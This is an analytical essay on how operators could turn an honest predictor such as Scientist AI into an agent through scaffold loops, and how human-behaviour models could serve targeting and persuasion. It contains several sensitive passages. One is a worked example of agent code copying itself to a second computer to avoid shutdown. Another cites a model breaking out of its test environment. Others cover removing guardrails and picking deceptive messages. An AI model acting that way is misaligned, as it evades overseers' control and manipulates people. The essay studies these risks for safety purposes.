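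*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) concludes that a commercial laboratory robot and measuring instrument are enough for such a laboratory, with either free software or paid access to a language model. The system it describes mixed dyes to match a target color, running six campaigns of 48 rounds each without human intervention, for more than 24 hours in total. The average error fell from above 1 unit to about 0.01 on the scale that measures how much light the mixture absorbs. A language model appeared to reach the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing the next trial.

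Reported time savings are bigger for larger projects. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a catalyst search that took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. The article does not compare this with a team that actually did the work the slow way, and it attributes the savings to combining human expertise with the algorithm, not to automation alone.

Living things are harder to predict. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a system built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. It generated 1,933 hypotheses about how 16 amino acids affect the growth of brewer's yeast under stress, then planned experiments and had robots run many of the steps. Some predictions were wrong. The system predicted that the amino acid lysine would make yeast less tolerant of high sugar, but lysine protected the cells. *Учёные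 запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian article on the same work, reports that the system used failed experiments to plan its next steps. According to the article, people still prepared the solutions, carried some of the samples between machines and checked the plans for safety, though someone running their own laboratory could skip the safety check.

Hanke and colleagues worry about this combination because researchers are connecting biological models to AI agents and automated laboratories, and a loop that improves a protective protein could also improve a harmful one. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

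### When physical work is the bottleneck

None of these laboratories has shown that prediction can generally replace skilled work. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that a system at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory turned written goals into robot instructions, but the robot could fully carry out only two of the five test experiments. Zitnik and co-authors (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, say that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. They contrast mathematics, where a computer can check a huge number of candidates for almost nothing, with biology, where a test is slow and expensive and often settles only part of the question.

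Asharq Al-Awsat notes that algorithms already propose materials faster than laboratories can test them. If testing is the bottleneck, a predictor would help by picking out the few ideas worth testing, not by adding more. It would help most where tests are slow and expensive, because each avoided trial would save more time and money.

How much the predictor helps depends on how the time divides between preparation and trials. Suppose the grower needs 24 months to equip a workshop and learn the techniques, and then one month per recipe. Searching at random would take her 34.5 months on average, and following the predictor's order would take 28.7, only 17% less. If she already has the skills and needs just one month to prepare, the predictor cuts her time from 11.5 months to 5.7, or by half. The physical-bottleneck argument is therefore much more reassuring about beginners than about organizations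 that already have a laboratory. The trial in which novices got no clear benefit from language models is consistent with this, though bad advice was part of the reason there.

A good predictor could also help with some of the skill. Suppose the grower's technique is shaky, so that even the right recipe works only 40% of the time in her hands. If she tries the favorite and it fails, the chance that it is the right recipe falls only from 40% to about 29%, because a failure was likely whichever recipe was right. The chance for the next recipe rises from 20% to about 24%, so she should try the favorite again, though a beginner might move on. Telling a bad recipe from a bad attempt is part of the expert judgment that SecureBio's researchers said takes years to learn. A calibrated predictor could do some of it for her if she could say how often her technique fails, but it couldn't improve the technique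 itself.

### Whether honest uncertainty deters

Uncertainty may discourage people from trying to cause harm. Several virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* had trouble seeing why anyone would use AI to misuse biology. One reason they gave was that biology is unpredictable, so an attacker might as well cause harm some other way. An honest predictor would often confirm this by giving a low probability of success or showing that nobody knows enough to predict the outcome.

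But that honesty can also help an attacker. Suppose 100 hobbyists are considering spending a year on a very difficult crystal. Ten of them have a 30% chance of success and the other 90 have a 1% chance, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each will try only if they think their chance is at least 10%.

If 100 potential attackers know only that their average chance of success is about 4%, none of them tries. If a predictor gives each of them their real chance, the ten strong candidates try and about three succeed. If all 100 start out overconfident, they all try and about 3.9 succeed, and the predictor reduces that to about three. In this example, accurate estimates cause about three successes in the realistic group and prevent about one in the overconfident group, because the people they deter would mostly have failed anyway.

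The effect of calibrated estimates on would-be attackers depends on whether they now overestimate or underestimate their chances of success, and nobody has good data on that. The virologists' argument also depends on biology staying unpredictable, while a scientific predictor is meant to make it more predictable. An attacker who is given a 2% chance of success for one idea can also ask the predictor about others.

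## How an operator can turn an honest predictor into an agent

In the examples so far, a person asked the questions, decided how to act on the answers and then acted. An operator, who controls the scaffold around a predictor, can have a short piece of code do the deciding and acting instead. The unchanged predictor still has no goals and still returns honest probabilities, but the system as a whole now pursues whatever goal the operator gave it.

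In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues planned for the system to keep no memory between queries. In explaining this choice, they acknowledged that anyone who wanted an agent could feed the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query. They also warned that a user could turn the system into an agent intentionally or inadvertently.

### The predict-and-choose loop

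Suppose a tennis player wants a match on Saturday. She needs a court and an opponent. She runs a predictor on her own computer, with code that can send messages for her, and the code repeats four steps:

1. List the messages it could send next, such as a booking request to a particular club.
2. For each message, ask the predictor for the probability that she will play on Saturday if the code sends it.
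3. Send the message with the highest probability.
4. Add the reply to a running record, and include that record in the next round of queries.

Together, the parts have all three ingredients of agency. The predictor supplies the intelligence, and the email account supplies the means of acting. The goal-directedness comes from the words "she will play on Saturday" and the rule to take the highest number, neither of which is in the predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent as carrying a persistent state that stores its goals and its situation, and they design Scientist AI so that two identical queries get the same result. Step 4 restores the persistent state with a text file that the code attaches to every query.

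A person can take the actions in this loop instead of software. A club secretary who asks a predictor every morning for the best next step, and always takes it, has built the same system, except that he sends the messages himself.

The wording of the query in step 2 matters. Perhaps most people who write to the expensive club on the hill do play on Saturday, because they are members with regular partners. The probability of a match, given that somebody wrote to that club, would then be high, but writing there would not give this player a partner. The code has to ask what would happen if it sent the message. Statisticians mark the difference with the symbol "do", so the rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest value of:

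Q(goal | do(*a*), record)

Here Q is the probability that the Predictor returns.

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 should be able to estimate how much an action would change the probability of an outcome. They could not easily remove this ability, because the guardrail uses it to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm. An operator could use the same kind of query for planning by replacing the harm with a goal and choosing the action that most raises the probability of reaching it.

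### Checking and trying again

Suppose a booking request and an invitation to a friend each succeed 60% of the time. If the player writes to only one club and one friend, her chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

The loop reads the replies, so it can try again. With one more club and one more friend to fall back on, and with each attempt independent of the last, each step succeeds unless both attempts fail:

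1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

Both steps then succeed 0.84 × 0.84 of the time, or about 71%. The predictor is no better than before, and the chance of success has nearly doubled. An unlucky week might run like this:

| Record so far | Next message | Probability that she plays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent | Ask the first club | 71% |
| First club is full | Ask the second club | 50% |
| Second club has a court | Invite the first friend | 84% |
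| First friend is busy | Invite the second friend | 60% |
| Second friend accepts | None needed | 100% |

Real retries are rarely independent, and if a second attempt always failed whenever the first did, checking would add nothing and she would be back at 36%. But the code can also use the record to choose a different kind of attempt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tournament has filled every court in town, and that without a tournament each club has a free court 75% of the time. A first request still succeeds 60% of the time. After one refusal, the probability of a tournament rises from 20% to 50%, and the chance at a second club in town falls to 37.5%. It is now better to try a club in the next town with a 50% chance, which would have been a worse first choice. She could have written a rule to switch towns after a refusal into a fixed plan, but only if she had thought of the tournament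 beforehand.

### How many queries it takes

With 10 possible messages at each of three steps, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 plans. A scaffold that rates every plan needs 1,000 queries. One that rates the 10 messages at each step and sends the best before moving on needs 30. With ten steps, the first scaffold would need 10 billion queries and the second 100.

This saving depends on asking about the goal at every step, not just the step itself. Suppose a court beside the motorway is free 90% of the time, but only 20% of invitations to play there succeed. A court in the park is free 60% of the time, and 60% of invitations succeed. If the code queries the predictor for which booking is more likely to go through, it picks the motorway. If it queries for which is more likely to lead to a match, it gets 18% for the motorway and 36% for the park, so it picks the park.

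To return those numbers, the predictor has to account for everything that could follow, including what the code will do next. The predictor now does the looking ahead that the scaffold did before. With a weaker predictor, the operator would have to make the code examine later steps explicitly, and the number of queries would rise back towards 1,000.

The loop also cannot choose an action that is not on its list of candidates. The Predictor only rates statements, so the operator, the Explainer or an ordinary language model has to supply the candidates.

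The more plans the code searches, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor has badly overrated. Suppose that one plan in every 1,000 is hopeless but gets a 99% rating by error. The chance of meeting such a plan is 0.1% for someone who asks about a single plan, about 3% over 30 plans, and about 63% over 1,000. When the search includes one, the code will usually choose it, because it has the highest rating. If more computing power makes confident errors rare, as Bengio and colleagues argue, a more powerful Predictor would be both a more trustworthy adviser and a more reliable planner for whoever runs the loop.

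### Asking what an expert would do

An operator can also ask the predictor what somebody good at the job would do, instead of asking which action works. In Bengio and colleagues' example of how Scientist AI could become an agent, a system repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and outside code carries out the answers.

The Predictor might assign an 80% probability to the statement that a chess grandmaster would move the rook in a certain position. This is a prediction about grandmasters and could be perfectly calibrated, but someone playing from that position can also treat it as an instruction and move the rook.

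Existing language models already work somewhat like this. Bengio and colleagues point out that if someone puts a goal in the input, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would probably have written. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that such a person would write a particular text.

The 2026 paper separates predicting how agents behave from being an agent that shapes its predictions to get results. An honest Predictor can model planning and deception in others without planning or deceiving, but the system around it can do both. If the tennis player's code asks what a shameless person would write to make a busy friend cancel his plans, the most likely answer might be a made-up story about a visiting champion. The code would then send the friend a lie, even though the Predictor had answered accurately.

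This method doesn't require the predictor to work out consequences, but it copies the expert's habits as well as their skill. If grandmasters often settle for a draw to protect their prize money, an honest predictor will name the drawing move. The operator could instead ask about a player better than any who has ever lived, but the predictor would have little data to go on and, if well calibrated, should spread its probability thinly over many moves.

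The operator could also combine the two methods by asking what experts would do, keeping the three most likely actions at each step and rating only those against the goal. Over three steps, that takes nine ratings instead of 30.

Fornasiere and colleagues proposed a rule against public users asking how an agent would behave, which would close this second route to them. The rule would not block the predict-and-choose loop, which consists entirely of factual questions, so a user could in principle run a slow version through the interface unless the filter for harmful questions stopped it. An operator could remove both the rule and the filter.

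### Aims that nobody wrote down

The tennis player's code has one goal, but it may take actions that seem to serve another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her brother will switch the computer off before the code has sent anything. Her chance of a match is then 0.9 × 71%, or about 64%. The code therefore picks the action on its list that copies the job to a second computer her brother doesn't use, because this brings the chance back to 71%.

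AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental goals" for aims that help achieve almost any other goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. If joining a club guaranteed the player a court, her chance of playing on any one Saturday would rise from 71% to 84%. That may not be worth a fee for a single match. If the goal were to play as often as possible over 52 Saturdays, membership would raise the expected number of matches from about 37 to about 44, and getting money for the fee would become worthwhile. Instrumental goals become more useful to the loop as its main goal becomes longer-term and more open-ended.

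An honest predictor has no preference among outcomes, and it would return the same numbers to operators with opposite goals. The preference arises when the scaffold around the predictor compares those numbers and picks the option with the highest. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the risks of instrumental goals could return if people asked Scientist AI for action plans, even with no formal reward. They worried that picking high-probability plans might resemble reward maximization, and that if a goal were hard to reach within the safety rules, the plans could exploit loopholes in those rules.

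The 2026 safety theorem does not protect against this. It assumes that harm requires many errors, but the code that copied itself to a second computer relied only on correct forecasts.

The predictor's honesty gives the operator better information. The tennis player could ask how likely it is that her joining the club would take a place from a junior player. If the answer is 70%, she might decide not to join, but someone less considerate could join anyway. Code that queries the predictor only about matches never receives that number. The guardrail exists partly to run the queries that an operator leaves out, but an operator who doesn't want them run can switch it off.

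A predictor could restrain a malicious operator by giving him misleading answers, but only if it had a preference about what he does with them. Scientist AI is carefully designed to have no such preferences. This makes its answers trustworthy, but it also leaves the predictor unable to prevent their misuse.

### The older argument about tools and oracles

Researchers were arguing over this conversion long before Scientist AI. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, posted an exchange between its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports AI safety research. Karnofsky had sketched a "tool" AI in a few lines of code that predicted and scored the outcome of each possible action, then reported the best action to the user. Tallinn asked whether it wouldn't be rather trivial to extend such a tool into a general agent. The main difference between the two programs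 is that the tennis player's code sends the best message, while Karnofsky's would display it.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part where he criticized the institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximize. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

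Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that a planner powerful enough to matter could recommend plans whose consequences no reader would foresee. Somebody would have to work out which consequences the system should look for and show to the user, which overlaps with the work of making an agent safe. An honest predictor partly answers this objection because users can ask it about any consequence, though they still have to think of the question.

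The same year, *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined "oracle" AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an online summary of the idea, the paper covers physical confinement, the danger that an oracle might manipulate the people talking to it, and which queries are safe to ask. Those precautions mainly protect people from the oracle and don't restrain an operator who wants to carry out its plans.

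Bengio and colleagues present their design as a departure from this older work on confinement, because it tries to prevent the system from ever developing preferences during training. This is a better answer than confinement to the fear that an oracle might scheme. But it has little bearing on Tallinn's question, because an operator can add a line of code to a tool just as easily however the tool was made harmless.

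*Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, argues that a tool could recommend its own conversion into an agent. If its controller asks for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available, that plan will use those resources as effectively as possible. The AI itself is one of them, and may be the most powerful, so the best plan may well be to let the AI act. The tennis player might get that advice if she asked an honest predictor whether to send the messages herself or leave the code running all week.

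The essay's argument holds even if the tool has no hidden motive and only gives good advice. It requires a controller who asks an open-ended question and then follows the answer. A controller who wanted to keep the system as a tool could rule out plans that turn it into an agent, but a malicious one would have no reason to.

### Agency in audited code

In response to the objection that useful systems have to be agents, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the Predictor non-agentic and either putting any agency the system needs into explicit scaffold code or leaving it with people. The scaffold can search the web, query databases and run programs for the Predictor.

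They allow tool calls only to reduce the error in the current answer, and the results may enter the Predictor only as information to condition on. New documents must first go through contextualization, the step that separates facts from claims. If a learned component picks the tools, its training must reward more accurate predictions, not effects in the world. Explicit, audited criteria must govern every choice the scaffold makes, including which answers it releases.

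This is an improvement over training a single network to act. Any goals in the trained network are spread over a huge number of weights, and nobody can yet reliably read them. The goal in the tennis player's scaffold is one line of text. An auditor can read it, check the list of permitted messages and go through the record of what the code did. An honest company or hospital using such a system could find out fairly quickly if someone had given it the wrong goal.

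However, the auditor can't tell what the system will do from reading the goal. The plan comes from the Predictor's numbers as the loop runs, and nothing in "maximize the chance of a match on Saturday" suggests the second computer. The auditor would learn of it from the record only afterwards, unless they had asked the Predictor beforehand which actions the code was likely to take.

Auditing helps much less if the operator is malicious. He wrote the goal, so he learns nothing new from seeing it written out. He may choose the auditor or have none, and he can change the code after the audit. The 2026 safety argument depends on the criteria being audited, but nothing in the Predictor enforces this. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

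That future work could help a malicious operator. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, would be a good starting point for a safer general agent. If LawZero publishes a good scaffold for this, anyone who has the Predictor's weights, legitimately or by theft, could delete the guardrails and keep the rest.

The 2025 proposal also says the world might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself, partly because hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. It argues that regulation and treaties could reduce that danger but not remove it. If that is right, non-agentic AI would delay the need for safe agents but not end it.

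Laws on AI mostly attach duties to whoever builds or supplies a system, which makes it awkward to regulate an operator who turns a predictor into an agent. The European Union's AI Act, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine in *Regulating AI Agents*, divides duties among the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it and the organization that deploys the system. They argue that agents widen the gaps between what each party knows. A company that supplied a predictor might see only a stream of factual questions while its customer ran an agent. They also find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, though a voluntary code for general-purpose models sets out much more extensive measures. They conclude that rules built around a single model or system will probably miss risks that arise only when someone deploys it.

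### What a scaffold adds, and what it costs

Converting a predictor matters less if the resulting agent performs poorly, and how much checking and retrying help depends on the task. In the tennis example, they raised success from 36% to 71%. If the player could invite only one friend, with no second attempt, success would be 0.84 × 0.6, or 50%. In a chain of ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, a fixed plan works 35% of the time and a plan with one independent retry per step works 90% of the time. A scaffold therefore helps most with long jobs made of easy steps that the code can check and repeat with little effort, as in much office work and programming, and least where a failure uses up something scarce or reveals the plan.

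There is little real evidence on the size of the gain. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it ended the month with a loss after selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

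Anthropic changed the models and the scaffold together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The result at the newspaper also suggests that what worked in one office worked less well with people who tried harder to exploit the system. A calibrated predictor might have caught some of the mistakes by estimating each price's chance of making a profit, but it would have had to account for customers who lied.

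Zhang's replay of microfluidics measurements comes closer to the predict-and-choose loop, but it shows what a trained model adds to a search. An operator wants to know what the search adds to a predictor, and nobody can measure that for Scientist AI until a trained Predictor exists. The obvious experiment would give the same Predictor the same harmless tasks, first with a fixed plan and then with a loop, and count successes and queries.

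It is also unclear how much the extra computation would limit an operator. A network trained as an agent can produce its next action directly, so a three-step errand takes three outputs. The loop takes 30 ratings for the same errand, or 600 evaluations if the Predictor averages over 20 of the Explainer's sketches for each rating. This hardly matters for a tennis match, but it could make the converted predictor useless for tasks that take thousands of steps or where delays of seconds matter. Operators could reduce the computation by shortlisting actions, and many malicious plans would not be urgent.

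In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that predictors will lose to agents. He expects systems that only do computation to support humans to be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents that act on their own. Agents would win commercially because people would not have to approve each step. In his view, they would also learn better, because a system that learns to choose actions can use the same skill to choose its own data, tools and calculations.

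*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and the business case is good. It also claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. That model was trained with rewards for solving problems, so the incident is better evidence about commercial incentives than about a Predictor trained without such rewards.

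The counterargument is that most of the intelligence may come from prediction. Language models got a large part of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and developers added the machinery for acting later. If that pattern holds, a fairly simple scaffold could turn a strong predictor into a strong agent. Bengio and colleagues need something like this to be true for Scientist AI to compete, but it would also make conversion worthwhile for a malicious operator. If Gwern is right, a converted predictor would lag behind purpose-built agents, and the operator would do better to use one of those.

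*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if predictors make good planners, systems that plan without acting build up a stock of planning ability that becomes available all at once when agents arrive. The paper suggests that, since people will build agents anyway, it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that the first powerful agents appear while that stock is still small. This would bring forward the danger it is meant to reduce, and it assumes that nobody can control who adds the ability to act. That assumption might be wrong for a predictor whose weights never leave a well-guarded institution.

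How much the operator gains depends on what other agents he can use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents as already mainstream, used to write software, run business tasks and handle personal chores. Converting a predictor adds to the risk only if the result can do something that those agents can't do or refuse to do. The converted predictor might be more accurate about the world, which would help most in fields where existing agents fail because their knowledge is wrong. It would also lack the trained refusals of commercial agents, and its operator could switch off the guardrail.

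## Models of human behaviour used for targeting, surveillance and persuasion

To arrange a tennis match, the code in the earlier example had to predict how a friend would respond to an invitation. Many questions about the world depend on what people will do, so a predictor with a good model of the world needs a good model of people. Bengio and colleagues expected this in their 2025 proposal, in which Scientist AI learns to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it.

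Anyone who can predict how people would respond to each of several messages can send the one that works best. The predictor doesn't have to write or send anything, and an operator can use its accurate predictions to deceive others. Suppose it estimates that a false rumor about long queues would keep 8% of readers away from a town meeting, and that an accurate notice about parking would keep away 3%. An operator who wants low attendance would then choose the rumor.

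### Choosing a message and matching it to people

Suppose a library writes to its lapsed members, half of them parents of young children and half students. Letter A, about story hours, persuades 6% of the parents and 2% of the students to rejoin. Letter B, about late opening, persuades 1% of the parents and 3% of the students. If everyone gets A, 4% rejoin, and if everyone gets B, 2% do. If the parents get A and the students get B, 4.5% rejoin.

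A library that chose between the letters at random would persuade 3% of recipients on average. Predicting which letter works better overall adds 1 percentage point, and predicting which works better for each group adds another half point. These gains depend on how each group responds to each letter. If each letter persuaded 6% of a different group and nobody in the other, sending everyone the same letter would do no better than choosing at random, but matching letters to groups would double the result.

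Matching also requires the library to know which members are students. If it classifies a share q of its members correctly, the matched mailing persuades (1.5 + 3q)% of all members. Sending everyone letter A persuades 4%, so matching does worse if the library misclassifies more than one member in six. With a calibrated predictor, the library could avoid this loss by sending letter B only to members whose predicted probability of being a student is above five-sixths.

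Statisticians call the average advantage of one message over another a main effect. When that advantage differs between groups, such as students and parents, they call the difference an interaction. An operator needs to predict only main effects to choose the best single message, but has to predict interactions to personalize it.

### A model trained on ten million choices

The best-known general model of human choice is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote every experiment out in ordinary language so that one model could learn from gambling games, memory tests and many other tasks. The extra training took about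 five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than the original language model in every experiment, and better than specialized psychological models in all but one. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the original model and 57% for the specialized ones (converted from the paper's logarithmic scores). It also did better on a task with a new cover story about magic carpets, and on logic problems, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

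That improvement is real but fairly modest, and it comes from laboratory tasks in which the model sees a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Simulating a whole participant is harder because the model must build on its own earlier answers. Binz and colleagues found realistic results on three such tests, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur's simulated behavior diverges systematically from human data.

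*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behavior without proposing any mechanism of thought. This is a serious problem for psychologists but hardly matters to the library, which can pick the better letter without knowing why parents like it. An explanation would matter more if the library wanted to write a new kind of letter. Scientist AI is meant to supply causal explanations, so if it works it should help with both tasks.

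### Predicting which message works

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 469 measured effects and about 119,000 participants. GPT-4 answered as the participants might have, and comparing its answers across the versions of each experiment gave the predicted effects. These correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering published results.

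GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. This error would not mislead someone who only wants to choose the best message. If the library's predictor doubled its figures to 8% and 4%, letter A would still be the better choice, but the library would overestimate how many members the mailing would bring back.

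Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write such a post but still help someone find the most effective one in an existing collection. Developers usually train language models to refuse requests for harmful text, but the Predictor writes no text, and ranking posts by their likely effect is close to what its designers built it to do.

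Predictions are less reliable for some subjects and for interactions. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics field experiments, but the models had trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are subjects political manipulators often use. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. This suggests that current models are better at choosing a message than at working out which people should receive which message.

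### Simulating one person

A model given detailed information about each person might do better. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money. The researchers then gave a language model one participant's data at a time and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. In the current version of the study, the model is Claude Opus 5.5.

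On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, always choosing the most common answer was correct 59.3% of the time. A simulation given only the person's demographic details scored 60.4%, and one given the interview and survey answers scored 72.8%. Participants who took the survey again two weeks later gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so the fuller simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and people's own consistency.

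The extra information did not help with the money games. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the information, compared with 0.21 when participants repeated the games. The simulated players behaved too much like textbook rational actors. This is an important weakness for someone who wants to influence what people do, because stated opinions are easier to predict than choices with something at stake.

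A model can predict most individual answers correctly and still be poor at telling people apart. If nearly everyone likes ice cream and dislikes tax forms, a model that predicts this for everyone will be right about most people, but it can't be used to tell who is more likely to join a library. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with one another on each question and found that simulations built from detailed personal data matched the real differences only weakly, with a correlation about as low as that between height and intelligence. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) likewise found that simulations improved predictions about groups more than about individuals, and did worst on subjective questions and rare answers.

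Few manipulators could interview their targets for two hours, but companies routinely keep survey panels, loyalty program data and customer databases, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) proposes building simulations of individuals from such records. Even weak predictions may be worth having if they cost almost nothing. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested whether a model could guess how Serbian participants would react to social media posts. The model scored 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study warns that someone with no training data and little expertise could run thousands of simulated readers and use them to write posts that spread.

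### When conversation adds more than prediction

The largest experiments on AI persuasion test conversations, which lets researchers measure how much of the persuasion comes from prediction and how much from the exchange itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the model tried to move the rating towards a position the researchers had chosen.

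Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same models. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than these messages did, which implies that the messages moved them by about 7 points. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also built a predictor much like the library's. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the other person's mind. Another model then wrote 12 or 20 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With replies chosen this way, a small open model that can run on a laptop moved opinions by about 9 points, up from 6, and matched or beat a much larger commercial model.

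The table gives the gains from these experiments in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | What it requires | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting arguments to the person | Personal data | 0.4 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, commercial models | A predictor and a chatbot | 0.6 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, open models | A predictor and a chatbot | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | A chatbot | 2.3 |
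| Conversation instead of a written message | A chatbot and a willing listener | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Personalization gave the smallest gain, at most 1 point with any method. For someone who already has a leading commercial chatbot, the predictor added only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues believe a better setup would achieve more, because their predictor could choose only among replies written under the same instructions. A stronger scientific predictor might also find differences between people that theirs missed, but there is little evidence so far that these differences matter much.

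Choosing replies by their predicted effect made the conversations slightly less truthful, reducing the share of accurate claims among the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had trained the system to produce false claims. It was trained to estimate persuasion, and the most persuasive replies happened to contain more errors. An honest Predictor in the same role would produce the same result if its estimates were accurate and the operator's code chose replies by those estimates alone.

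*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, did not tell participants whether a human or a machine was writing. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and could choose the issues and prepare for them in advance. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

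The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 90 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It also did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and review their earlier conversations. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

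In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

A scientific predictor that answers questions with probabilities can't produce this flood of claims by itself. An operator would have to connect it to a chatbot, which anyone can already get. But the predictor can choose between finished messages without a chatbot, because letters, posters, headlines and advertisements don't involve a conversation.

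Both studies have limits that suggest persuasion would be harder in a real campaign. The participants were paid, and most people would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. When Hackenburg and his co-authors contacted the 2026 participants again in September, usually after about 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An operator might avoid this decline by timing a message for the week of a vote, or by repeating the conversation, which nobody has yet tested.

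LawZero's proposals address some of this. The suggested ban on asking how an agent would behave might stop a public user from asking how a neighbor would react to a letter. It is less clear whether the ban would cover asking what share of 10,000 readers would rejoin a library, which looks like a question of fact. Bengio and colleagues also worried in 2025 that publishing an election forecast might change the result. They suggested having the system forecast as if it did not exist, and withholding any forecast that would influence an election. Forecasting this way keeps the prediction from being self-fulfilling, but it doesn't stop a campaign from using the forecast privately to choose its advertisements.

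### Predictions about named people

Surveillance uses the same models to find out what someone is like or will do, and the operator may never send that person a message. One method is to infer traits that people have not disclosed. *The AI interviewer* cites research in which language models inferred people's personality from ordinary chats better than earlier software did. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that when models guess personality from a person's writing, their answers often stay close to the population average. Because most people are near the average, a model can have a low average error this way and still fail to identify anyone unusual.

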